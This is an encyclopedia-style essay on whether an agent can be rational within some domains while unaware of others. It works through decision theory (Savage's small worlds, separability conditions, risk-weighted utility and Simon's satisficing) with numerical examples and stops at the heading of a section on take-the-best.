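# Limited-domain rationality: whether an agent can be rational in some domains while ignorant of others

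## What it means to be rational within a domain

An agent has limited-domain rationality when it forms beliefs and makes choices well on some questions while knowing little or nothing about others. A surgeon may be very good at judging when to operate but have no idea how to value a bond. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a person is rational without qualification, rational only about surgery, or merely skilled. The debate spans decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose; epistemology, which studies knowledge and justified belief; and the psychology of judgement.

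A domain is a set of questions, together with the variables that affect their answers, within which an agent forms beliefs and makes choices. Surgery is a domain, and so is choosing a flat to rent. If bond prices have no effect on an operation, the surgeon's ignorance of them doesn't harm the patient. Problems arise when the result of an agent's choice depends on something the agent knows nothing about. For example, an operation may succeed only if the patient can afford the drugs that follow it, and the surgeon may never have thought about what drugs cost.

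### Ignorance, unawareness and irrationality

An agent is ignorant when it can pose a question but doesn't know the answer, and unaware when it lacks the question itself, so the possibility plays no part in its reasoning. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and illustrates it with the sale of a firm whose shares stand at $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off each share, but not whether it will come, and has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. The buyer is ignorant about the innovation and unaware of the lawsuit.

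Irrationality is a fault in how an agent uses the beliefs and information it has. The owner would be irrational if he were convinced that the lawsuit was coming but valued his shares as though it were not. Without further argument, neither his ignorance of the outcome nor his failure to imagine the innovation counts as irrational.

Unawareness needs its own treatment because the usual mathematical model of knowledge has no room for it. In that model an event is a set of possible states of the world, and an agent knows an event when it holds in every state the agent considers possible. Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that four mild assumptions, which Schipper sets out with a short proof, rule unawareness out altogether:

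- Plausibility: an agent unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- Introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of some specific event.
- Reflection: an agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: an agent always knows the trivial event that some state or other obtains.

Suppose an agent is unaware of the lawsuit. By reflection, it is unaware of its own unawareness. By plausibility, it then does not know that it does not know of that unawareness. But by introspection, "not knowing of that unawareness" is true in every state, so it is the trivial event, which the agent knows by necessitation. This contradicts the previous step, so in this model no agent is ever unaware of anything. Later models avoid this result by giving different agents different sets of possibilities. In 2009, the economist Jing Li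 started from a list of yes-or-no questions and gave each agent only some of them, which is close to the everyday idea that an unaware person cannot even ask the question.

Unawareness and disbelief also affect choice differently. An event is null for an agent when her preferences between acts never depend on what the acts would yield if the event occurred. If a buyer is certain that no lawsuit will come, the lawsuit is null for her, but its absence is not, because she cares what she gets if there is no lawsuit. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, characterises the unaware buyer as one for whom the lawsuit and its absence are both null. This is awkward to test directly, because an experimenter who offers her a bet on the lawsuit also tells her that there might be one.

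### Why the agent's information sets the standard

People usually judge whether a choice was rational by the information the agent had, and leave aside how things turned out. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone wants a gin and tonic, believes that the glass in front of him holds one, and drinks; the glass holds petrol. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, divide the case in two. In one version a barman has served the drink on request, and it looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other it looks and smells like petrol and is standing in a mechanic's garage. What the drinker has reason to do depends on the body of information that supplies the reasons:

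| Reasons relative to | Disguised petrol | Obvious petrol |
|---|---|---|
| the facts | refrain | refrain |
| the evidence | drink | refrain |
| the drinker's beliefs | drink | drink |

If we judged by the facts, we would call the customer in the bar irrational, although he made no mistake he could have avoided. We would also excuse the man in the garage if we judged by belief alone. Fogal and Worsnip argue that evidence is the most plausible standard for whether an attitude is reasonable, and by that standard the customer is rational despite his ignorance.

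Unawareness is harder to classify because much depends on exactly what an unaware agent's evidence consists of, and Fogal and Worsnip take no stand on that. A brown stain on a ceiling is evidence of damp to anyone who knows what damp does. A visitor who has never heard of damp does nothing wrong by not suspecting it, unless the stain is evidence for them too, in which case they have failed to respond to it.

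### Coherence and responsiveness to reasons

Epistemic rationality is, roughly, believing what one's evidence supports. Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Both raise the question of whether an agent's attitudes need only fit one another or must also fit something outside them.

Fogal and Worsnip hold that responding to reasons (substantive rationality) and being coherent (structural rationality) are separate requirements, and they argue for this by counting mistakes. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. His belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence, which is one mistake. After several failed attempts, he also believes that he cannot fly. This belief fits his evidence but contradicts his other two, which is a second mistake. His brother Tim shares the delusion but believes that he can fly. Tim has one more belief that goes against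 the evidence than Tom does, so he is worse at responding to reasons, but his beliefs are consistent, so he is more coherent.

Some philosophers reject this division and reduce rationality to coherence alone, others to responsiveness alone. Benjamin Kiesewetter has objected that bare coherence could not be something an agent ought to have, and so is not a genuine kind of rationality. Still, the cases of Tom and Tim seem hard to describe with only one notion, whichever of the two has authority.

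*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The cases of Tom and Tim are hard to describe with one notion only, whichever notion carries authority."*

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many theorists hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent actually has, and does not require a view on every pair of options. On this view, a surgeon who has formed no preference between two bonds is not being irrational. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add that it must be possible to fill such gaps without contradiction.

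An agent with many opinions cannot achieve full coherence. Checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take 2¹⁴⁰ rows, about 1.4 × 10⁴². The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, drawing on the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to do this. Some epistemologists conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people. Others keep it as an ideal that better reasoners approach more closely.

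### Expected utility

The orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty has four ingredients. Acts are the things the agent can do, states are the circumstances outside its control, consequences are what results from an act in a state, and probabilities measure how likely the states are. A utility is a number that expresses how much the agent prefers a consequence. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities:

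EU(act) = Σ P(consequence, given the act) × U(consequence)

Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. If she leaves it, she either gets wet (0) or walks dry and unencumbered (10). Taking it has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, leaving it has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. She ranks the consequences in the same order both times, so in this example the choice also depends on how much each consequence matters to her.

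Expected utility theory is largely a theory of coherence. It leaves open whether the walker's probability of 0.6 is reasonable given the clouds and whether her dislike of umbrellas makes sense. It also takes the list of states as given. If a gale would break the umbrella and the walker has never considered wind, she can still do the arithmetic correctly from an incomplete list.

The theory is too demanding in one respect. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 work gave it a standard form, pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes him as inclined to believe that allowing for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

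### Variables and weights

A simple model shows where the limits of a domain affect a decision. Let *V* be all the variables that affect the outcome. The perceived variables *P* are those in *V* that the agent can observe or has a concept of, and the considered variables *S* are those in *P* that the agent uses in the decision. Each considered variable has a weight *w* that measures how much it counts, and the weights add up to 1. A choice rule turns the considered variables and their weights into a decision. The simplest rule multiplies an option's score on each considered variable by that variable's weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total.

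Take two flats, scored from 0 to 10, where a higher score is better:

| | Rent | Commute | Dryness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Flat B | 5 | 8 | 9 |

A tenant who considers only rent and commute, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, scores apartment A at 6.8 and apartment B at 5.9, and rents A. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the tenant scores A at 5.6 and B at 6.8, and rents B. Two tenants could differ in this way without either making a mistake, since one may be short of money and the other short of time.

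Now let dryness count for 0.30 and keep rent and commute in their original ratio, which gives them 0.49 and 0.21. Flat B wins by 6.83 to 5.66. Suppose that 0.30 is the weight a tenant with asthma would endorse on reflection. Such a tenant might still rent flat A, for any of these reasons:

- Dryness is not perceived. The tenant grew up in a desert, has no concept of damp, and compares the flats on rent and commute alone.
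- Dryness is perceived but unused. The tenant knows about damp and leaves it out, perhaps because two variables are easier to compare than three.
- Dryness has too little weight. At 0.10, with the other two in the same ratio, A still wins by 6.42 to 6.21. The flats tie when dryness has a weight of about 0.13.
- Dryness is considered, but its value is unknown. A tenant who gives it the full 0.30 and expects a score of 6 from both flats gets 6.56 for A and 5.93 for B.

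An observer who saw only the signed lease could not tell these tenants apart, but each would need something different to change their mind. A damp survey would be enough for the tenant who does not know the scores, and a reminder would be enough for the one who left dryness out. The tenant from the desert would first have to learn what damp is.

These cases also call for different criticisms. The tenant who gives dryness too little weight has chosen badly by the standard of his own ends, which is an instrumental fault. The tenant who doesn't know the scores is simply ignorant. Whether it was reasonable to leave dryness out depends on whether the attention he saved was worth the risk.

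The closest formal relative of this model is in Dietrich and List's *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013). They let an agent's preferences depend on its motivating reasons, which are the propositions about the options that actually affect what it prefers. They write that an agent seems to need a concept of something to be motivated by it, but that having the concept may not be enough. In their example, a policy maker can distinguish abstractly between policies that lead to war and those that do not, but still prefers an invasion that secures cheap oil because he fails to grasp what a war involves.

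Dietrich and List impose two conditions. An agent must be indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both, and its preference between two options must not change when it gains a new motivating reason that is true of neither. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when a single ranking of combinations of reasons, which they call a weighing relation, generates the agent's preferences whichever reasons motivate it. The policy maker's preference can therefore reverse once war begins to matter, without any change in the underlying ranking, much as flat B overtook flat A while rent and commute kept their ratio.

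Numerical weights are a stronger assumption than a weighing relation. In another of their examples, a buyer compares cars that each have exactly two of three features (speed, size and environmental friendliness). The buyer's preferences satisfy both conditions, but speed outranks size, size outranks friendliness, and friendliness outranks speed. No fixed set of weights can reproduce this cycle. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards the theory as essentially multi-attribute utility theory, a family of methods that score options on several attributes, rebranded and made somewhat more flexible.

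Dietrich and List's later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), drops the assumption that the agent sees the options as the modeller does. A shopper may compare yoghurts on fat and flavour and ignore whether the producer's methods are sustainable. An observer who includes sustainability in the comparison may think the shopper has made an error, even though she has made none by her own standards.

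### Four positions

A tenant who has never heard of damp may reason correctly about rent and commute but choose the wrong flat. Four positions differ on when such an agent counts as rational. The first develops Savage's idea of a small world, a simplified decision problem that leaves out distinctions the full situation contains. It counts an agent as rational inside such a problem if the problem is separable, meaning that nothing left out could change the best choice. The second, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, holds that a way of choosing is rational only relative to an environment and to the information and computing power the agent has there. The third requires beliefs to cohere only within fragments, which are bodies of belief that guide some of an agent's actions or answers but are not available for others. The fourth holds that an agent is rational in every domain or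 in none.

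## The view that an agent can be rational inside a small world

Taken literally, Savage's theory describes an agent who decides once and for all how to live. He knew that nobody decides this way. People split life into smaller problems, such as whether to buy a car, and set the rest of the world aside while they work on each. Savage called such a simplified problem a small world, and the full problem, with every relevant distinction in it, the grand world.

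On the small-world view, an agent counts as rational inside a small world if the problem it faces there is separable, so that a fully aware agent with the same tastes would make the same choice. Defenders of this view have to explain when a problem is separable and how the agent could tell.

### Savage's two proverbs

Savage explained the difference with two proverbs. An agent who follows "look before you leap" plans for every contingency before acting, while one who follows "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" deals with problems as they arise. Taken to the extreme, the first proverb would require listing every state the world might be in and choosing a detailed policy for the rest of one's life. Savage thought this ridiculous, since people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He proposed combining the proverbs, so that an agent deals with one problem at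 a time and confines its attention to a world small enough to plan for every contingency in it.

In one of Savage's examples, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has two states (the egg is good or rotten), three acts and six consequences. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette can add that question to the problem, which then has four states. Savage could give no general rule for when to stop adding distinctions. He believed that choosing a small world was a matter of judgement and experience.

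However far the agent takes the analysis, the consequences in a small world remain uncertain. Savage imagined Jones choosing between buying a sedan or a convertible, each for $1,000, and keeping the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure things. But the convertible is more fragile, which is worth accepting only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm region. He would not want either car if he expected illness in the family to leave him short of money, and he would be glad to have one if he feared high inflation. Owning the convertible is therefore a gamble in the grand world, even though it counts as a consequence in the small world.

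### How a small world can distort probabilities

This matters because Savage's theory derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets. Suppose that *g* and *h* are two prizes and that the agent prefers *h*. Let *P*(*B*) be the probability of an event *B* in the grand world, and *Q*(*B*) the probability that the agent's bets reveal inside the small world. Savage showed that

Q(B) = P(B) × (average advantage of h over g if B happens) ÷ (average advantage of h over g overall)

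The two probabilities agree only if the better prize is better by the same amount, on average, whether or not *B* happens.

Suppose Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one equally likely. A convertible has utility 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, so its average utility is 2. Having no car has utility 0. A ticket that wins him the convertible if the summer is hot has expected utility 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Anyone who assumed that the car always had utility 2 would conclude that Jones gave a hot summer a probability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

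Jones might draw the same conclusion about himself and use it elsewhere. If someone offered him a $6 bet that paid $10 if the summer was hot, he would expect to gain $1.50, but on average he would lose $1. His choices among tickets for the convertible could still be perfectly consistent, so checking their consistency would not reveal the mistake.

This distortion does not affect utilities. Savage found, to his surprise, that if the small world satisfies his axioms, the average utility of a prize in the grand world always serves as its utility in the small world. He was also confident that the two worlds' probabilities agree in some cases, such as a lottery with numbered tickets, because the number on a ticket doesn't usually affect how much anyone enjoys a prize such as a car. But he had no test for this agreement that an agent could apply without surveying the grand world. He thought the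 danger of error was remote, but still "ground for caution".

### Whether the choice would survive refinement

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) holds that an agent has good grounds for a small-world choice if it expects the choice to survive refinement, meaning that the choice would still be best after the agent added the distinctions it left out. This condition does not require the agent to survey the grand world, and an agent who could do that would not need a small one.

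Expected utility theory suits this condition because it is partition invariant, meaning that an act has the same expected utility however finely the agent divides its outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), who cite Joyce on this invariance in *Risk writ large*, add that the utility of each coarse outcome must be the weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains.

The walker with the umbrella illustrates the proviso. She gave taking the umbrella a utility of 5 and leaving it an expected utility of 4. Suppose we divide the day's weather further by including a 0.4 chance, whether or not it rains, of a gale that would break an umbrella but make no difference to someone without one. If she reached her 5 by averaging a utility of 7 for an umbrella that holds and 2 for one that breaks, the finer calculation gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5, and she should still take it. If 5 was the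 utility of an umbrella that holds, and a broken one has utility 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of only 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, and she should leave it at home.

Joyce's condition is harder to apply when the agent is unaware of what it has left out. A walker who knows about gales but leaves them out can ask whether they would change her mind, but a walker who has never thought of wind cannot. At most, she can expect that whatever she has missed will not matter, perhaps because similar choices have turned out well before. But an agent could also expect this out of complacency, so the condition seems to justify a choice only if the agent's evidence supports the expectation.

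Joyce also argued that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, was inadequate because it did not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports this objection and proposes a variant of Lewis's theory to meet it.

### When unnoticed possibilities cannot change the choice

Another approach is to look for conditions under which refinement could not change the choice. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, describe the world by a list of yes-or-no propositions. Nature settles some, such as whether a hurricane strikes Galveston, and the agent settles others, such as whether she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston. An agent with limited awareness considers only some propositions of each kind. Grant and Quiggin ask when the choice that maximises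 her expected utility is also part of the best plan for a fully aware agent.

They assume that the two agents give the same probabilities to the events both of them consider. Let *a* be the utility of the consequences that the less aware agent notices, *b* the utility of those she does not, and *U* the utility of everything together. Two conditions are then enough for separability:

- Multiplicative utility: *a* depends only on propositions she considers and *b* only on propositions she does not. They combine as U = a + b + kab, where *k* is a constant and both 1 + ka and 1 + kb are always positive.
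- Independent beliefs: for the fully aware agent, the events that the other agent considers are statistically independent of the events she leaves out.

The constant *k* describes how the two parts interact. Good fortune in one part makes good fortune in the other more valuable if *k* is positive and less valuable if *k* is negative. If *k* is 0, the parts do not interact, and utility is additive.

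In the additive case the agent does not need independent beliefs. The expected value of *U* is the expected value of *a* plus the expected value of *b*, even when *a* and *b* rise and fall together. The agent's choice affects only the expected value of *a*, which she has already maximized.

If *k* is not 0, the formula for utility can be rewritten as a product:

1 + kU = (1 + ka)(1 + kb)

When two factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. This is not true in general, so this step requires independent beliefs. If *k* is positive, the best plan maximises the average of 1 + kU. The less aware agent maximises the average of 1 + ka by maximising her own expected utility, and the other factor cannot reverse her ranking because it is positive. If *k* is negative, the best plan minimises the average of 1 + kU. Since 1 + ka then falls as *a* rises, the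 same choice is still best.

One familiar kind of preference has this multiplicative form. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion has the same attitude to a given gamble however rich it is. Its utility for an amount of money *c* is 1 − e^(−αc), where the coefficient α measures how strongly it dislikes risk. Subtracting this utility from 1 leaves e^(−αc), and for two sums of money *c* and *d*,

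e^(−α(c + d)) = e^(−αc) × e^(−αd)

This is the product above with *k* equal to −1. Noticed and unnoticed money are therefore separable, as long as the agent's beliefs about them are independent.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that *b* depend only on propositions the agent does not consider. The tenant from the desert, who had no concept of damp, scored flats by adding up weighted variables. The additive case still does not protect them, because their choice of flat also determines how dry their home will be. For the surgeon, bond prices meet the requirement because operating does not change them, but the cost of the drugs a patient will need does not.

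### A gamble with unseen wealth

A simple gamble shows how each condition can fail. It offers even odds of winning 60 or losing 40, so the average gain is 10. Logarithmic utility is a standard way to represent someone who cares less about an extra dollar the richer they are. An agent with this utility prefers the option with the higher average logarithm of final wealth. At even odds, that is the option whose two possible final wealths have the larger product.

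Suppose the agent is aware of 100 in wealth. If it accepts the gamble, it ends with either 160 or 60. Since 160 × 60 = 9,600 is less than 100 × 100 = 10,000, it declines. But suppose it owns another 100 that it has not noticed. Accepting would then leave it with 260 or 160, and declining would leave it with 200. Since 260 × 160 = 41,600 is more than 200 × 200 = 40,000, it should accept. Accepting is right at any total wealth above 120, so even 21 of unnoticed wealth is enough to make the agent's choice wrong.

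The problem arises because logarithmic utility does not separate into one part for noticed money and another for unnoticed money. The gamble is a serious risk to someone with 100 and a smaller one to someone with 200. Beliefs do not cause the problem, because the extra 100 is certain and so cannot be correlated with the gamble.

If the agent instead has constant absolute risk aversion with a coefficient of 0.01, it prefers the option with the lower average of e^(−0.01c), where *c* is its gain. Declining the gamble gives 1. Accepting gives the average of e^(−0.6) and e^(0.4), which is about 1.02, so the agent declines. An extra 100 in wealth that the agent hasn't noticed would multiply both figures by e^(−1) and leave their order unchanged, so the agent reaches the right answer without knowing how rich it is.

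Independence fails if the agent's unseen wealth is connected to the gamble. Suppose the bet wins if a storm comes, and the same storm would destroy an uninsured shed worth 100 that the agent has forgotten it owns. If the agent accepts, it loses 40 either way, because in a storm it wins 60 but loses the shed, and without a storm it loses the 40 it bet. If it declines, it loses 100 in a storm and nothing otherwise. The figure for accepting is e^(0.4), or about 1.49. The figure for declining is the average of e^1 and 1, or about 1.86, which for this agent is as bad as a certain loss of about 62. Accepting is now right, because the bet works as insurance on the shed.

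The table also includes an agent with linear utility, who cares only about the average amount of money. In each case, the agent knows of 100 in wealth.

| Utility of money | No unseen wealth | A further 100 for certain | A further 100, lost exactly when the gamble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | accept | accept | accept |
| Constant absolute risk aversion (0.01) | decline | decline | accept |
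| Logarithmic | decline | accept | accept |

When utility is linear, values add. The gamble adds 10 on average whatever happens to the shed, so the connection between the gamble and the shed makes no difference.

Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent", and few people's attitudes to money are likely to fit them exactly. But the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. The logarithmic agent would be right to accept a gamble that wins 60 or loses 10 whether or not it had noticed the extra 100. An agent can therefore do well in a small world that is not separable if its best option is much better than the others. The conditions guarantee the right choice even when the options are close in value.

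If the theorem's conditions hold, telling the agent about possibilities it has missed gives it more to calculate without improving its decision, though doing so may help if the conditions fail. Grant and Quiggin extend the result to an agent whose awareness grows, and show that under similar conditions the agent has no reason to revise its earlier plans.

An agent whose small world is not separable can look irrational to an observer who models only that small world. Suppose the agent with constant absolute risk aversion remembers the shed. It accepts the bet on the storm but declines a bet on a coin with the same odds and prizes. To an observer who doesn't know about the shed, these choices seem to violate expected utility theory. According to Grant and Quiggin, Robert Bordley and Gordon Hazen argued more generally in 1992 that an agent's preferences inside a small world may not fit expected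 utility theory when separability conditions fail.

### Binmore's objection that few worlds are small

The theorem may apply to very little, even if it is correct. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage limited his theory to small worlds for a good reason, which many later economists have forgotten. Savage's axioms require consistent decisions but not accurate probabilities, so Binmore asks why an agent should care about satisfying them.

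His answer, which he presents as his reading of Savage, is that consistency is useful for testing one's gut feelings. Before applying the theory, an agent he calls Alice considers what probabilities she would find reasonable after receiving each piece of information she might later get. Her first answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they fit together, giving more weight to the ones she is surer of. Savage similarly changed his answers to a set of gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais after learning that those answers were inconsistent. This process produces Alice's initial probabilities. Updating them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is then only a kind of bookkeeping.

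Alice can finish this process only if she can think through everything she might learn. *Making decisions in large worlds* distinguishes small worlds, where this is always feasible, from large ones, where some possibilities cannot be considered until they arise. Binmore concludes that "most worlds of interest are large" and gives finance and science as examples. The credit crunch of 2007–08 surprised experts who had spent years studying markets, and Newton could not reasonably be blamed for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

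Binmore also suggests what Alice should do after a surprise. Her old probabilities may not determine how likely the newly imagined events are, but they do set limits. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportion, and Alice has probabilities only for red (1/3) and not red (2/3), then white has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. Binmore proposes that she evaluate bets using an average of the two, which departs somewhat from expected utility theory.

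Binmore still accepts the theory for games, which count as small worlds almost by definition, and for statistical work in which similar starting probabilities have worked well before. Even in simple experiments with urns like this one, though, most people avoid bets with unknown odds in ways that expected utility theory does not allow. Binmore and colleagues found much less of this when they made the setting more like a small world, but Binmore thinks the theory performs reasonably well only if experimenters also screen out subjects who fail some other test of rationality.

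How far this counts against the small-world view depends on what makes a world small. Binmore calls a world small if the agent can survey it in advance, whereas Grant and Quiggin focus on whether the things the agent leaves out could change its choice. A tenant can examine every combination of rent and commute and still choose a damp flat, because the comparison left out damp. A ticket holder in an ordinary lottery cannot survey the grand world, but nothing outside the lottery is likely to depend on the number drawn. Large worlds may therefore contain many separable problems, though neither Binmore's argument nor the theorem shows how common they are.

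His objection does more to weaken the agent's confidence that it faces such a problem. An agent that cannot survey the grand world cannot directly confirm that what it leaves out is irrelevant. Grant and Quiggin partly agree. In their framework, an agent can never know for certain that there are propositions it is unaware of, but past surprises can give it good reason to believe there are. They suggest that such an agent might modify expected utility or supplement it with rules of thumb, such as the precautionary principle.

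Unforeseen possibilities are only one way for a problem to fall outside Savage's theory. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, distinguishes three:

- Ambiguity: the agent cannot settle on a single set of probabilities.
- Option uncertainty: the agent does not know what consequence an act would have in some state.
- State space uncertainty: the agent's list of states is incomplete.

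Savage's omelette example shows how to handle option uncertainty. A cook who does not know what a rotten egg would do to the omelette can add a state for each possible answer. This works only for questions the agent can ask. An unaware agent has state space uncertainty, which it cannot remove this way because it cannot add states it has never thought of.

### Learning without a complete list

The same difficulty affects learning. The philosopher Simon Huttegger pointed out in 2017 that Bayesian accounts of learning assume the learner already knows the structure of its situation, though people often have only fragmentary information about it. A large world may contain finer distinctions that the learner cannot readily access.

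Someone who eats regularly at two restaurants can keep a running average of how good the meals have been at each and go where the average is higher. If neither restaurant changes much, this will usually lead to the better one. The diner doesn't need to begin, as a full Bayesian treatment would, with a list of everything that might affect the food, such as the chefs, the suppliers and the season, and a probability for every combination.

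However, the average becomes a poor guide when the chef leaves, because the diner never connected the food with who cooked it. So an agent can learn reasonably inside a small world that it did not choose carefully, but what it learns is reliable only while the conditions it has not noticed stay roughly the same. As with the forgotten shed, the agent's reasoning may be sound and still lead it wrong because something it has not noticed has changed or is correlated with its bets.

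### Risk-weighted utility and the loss of simplification

The defence of small worlds so far has relied on expected utility theory, which some philosophers reject because it forbids certain kinds of caution. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility. This theory values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of this probability, which makes unlikely improvements count for less.

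The theory can allow the preferences that Allais made famous. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and the theory weights each increase in utility by the square of the probability of getting at least that amount. The certain $1 million then has a value of 1 and the first gamble 0.9901. The 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million 0.0121. Both common preferences are therefore rational under these weights.

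But risk-weighted utility is not partition invariant, as Thoma and Weisberg show with a gamble that pays 0, 1 or 2 units of utility with equal probability. If the risk function squares probabilities, the gamble is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the two lower outcomes are combined into one, that outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, which has a risk-weighted value of 1/4. The gamble then offers a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, which is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Its risk-weighted value has fallen although only the description has changed, whereas its expected utility is 1 on either description.

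For this reason Buchak treats her theory as one for the grand world, where outcomes include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg reply that nothing is certain there, since someone who takes the million might still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. They model this by replacing each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Under this model the "certain" million has a risk-weighted value of about 0.887 and the first gamble about 0.900. The theory now recommends the gamble, so the example that made the theory attractive no longer supports it.

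Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of the probability, from 1 to 10, and found none that restored both preferences at that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 did. They consider a standard deviation of 0.1 too small, because the agent would have to be nearly certain that life with the million would go better than they had expected life to go without it. They acknowledge that other models might do better, so their result does not refute the theory, but it shows that a defender cannot simply assume that a verdict reached in the small world holds in the grand one.

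Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, raises a related objection. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts would have the same result in some event, that result should not affect which of them an agent prefers. Risk-weighted utility permits violations of this principle. Briggs argues that an agent who violates it can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off in every possible state than an alternative would have. Such an agent also can't simplify a decision by working out one part of a plan separately and treating the result as a fixed prize, because the value of that part depends on the rest of the plan.

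Buchak accepts that this is a practical drawback but maintains that her agents can still simplify their decisions "in natural ways". One possible response is to let agents decide how much detail matters to them. Thoma and Weisberg object that the theory's recommendations would then depend heavily on how an agent happened to describe the problem. They suggest that even an agent who accepts risk-weighted utility should use ordinary expected utility in small worlds. Buchak notes that, under some plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend much the same choices in the grand world, and only expected utility gives the same answer in both the small world and the grand world.

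This is an advantage for an agent who knows roughly what it is leaving out. A surgeon who ignores the weather when deciding whether to operate can use average figures for how patients recover, and expected utility theory guarantees that adding the weather back would not change the value of operating. The guarantee helps an unaware agent less. The tenant from the desert has no average that includes damp, so the tenant's score for flat A is too high whichever theory the tenant uses to calculate it.

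## The view that rationality is always relative to an environment

On the ecological view of rationality, a way of choosing is rational only relative to a kind of environment. An environment includes the problems an agent meets, the connections between the variables in them, and the information the agent can get. For example, a tenant who compares flats only on rent and commute will do well in a desert town, where every flat is dry, but badly in a rainy port, where some are damp. On this view, the tenant's way of choosing is rational in the town but not in the port, even though the tenant reasons the same way in both.

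The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton defend a strong form of this view. They think it is a mistake to look for a kind of rationality that works equally well in every domain. In *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (Brighton and Gigerenzer 2012), they accept that some problems have an optimal answer. A manufacturer, for example, can use geometry to find the soup can that uses the least tin. But an engineer designing a flight control system cannot prove that a design is optimal, because the conditions are too complex and uncertain, and may be misled by the idea that an optimal design exists.

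The ecological standard applies to methods rather than single choices. The man who drank disguised petrol in a bar was following a rule, "drink what the barman serves", that works in almost every bar, so one bad result does not count against it. But whether the rule counts as rational depends on how we describe the environment. It works very well across bars in general but very badly in bars where the barman poisons the drinks, and the customer may be unable to tell whether he is in one.

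### Simon's scissors and satisficing

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly informed maximiser of economic theory with an agent that has only the information and computing power real organisms have. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the agent's computational capacity. Neither blade alone explains how the scissors cut. Simon thought the task side could include facts about the organism itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted an organism's own limits, such as its top speed, among the conditions it may have to take as given.

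Chess was one of Simon's examples. To find the best move by working through every line of play, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He suggested that people satisfice instead. They set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it.

Suppose a tenant views flats one at a time, with scores equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and takes the first that meets an aspiration level *a*. The tenant needs 10/(10 − a) viewings on average and ends up with an average score of (10 + a)/2. A level of 7 takes about 3.3 viewings and yields 8.5, while a level of 9 takes 10 viewings and yields 9.5. If each viewing takes 0.1 points off the final score, the higher level is better, averaging 8.5 against about 8.2. If each takes off 0.3, the lower level is better, averaging 7.5 against 6.5. In a town where no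 flat scores above 6, a tenant with either level would search forever unless they lowered it.

In his early work, Simon kept expected utility as the ideal and wrote of people who satisfice because they "have not the wits to maximize". Many economists still treat a bounded agent as one that maximises after allowing for the resources that search and thought require. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make the stronger claim that an agent can sometimes predict more accurately by using less information, even when information and computation require no resources.

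### Take-the-best

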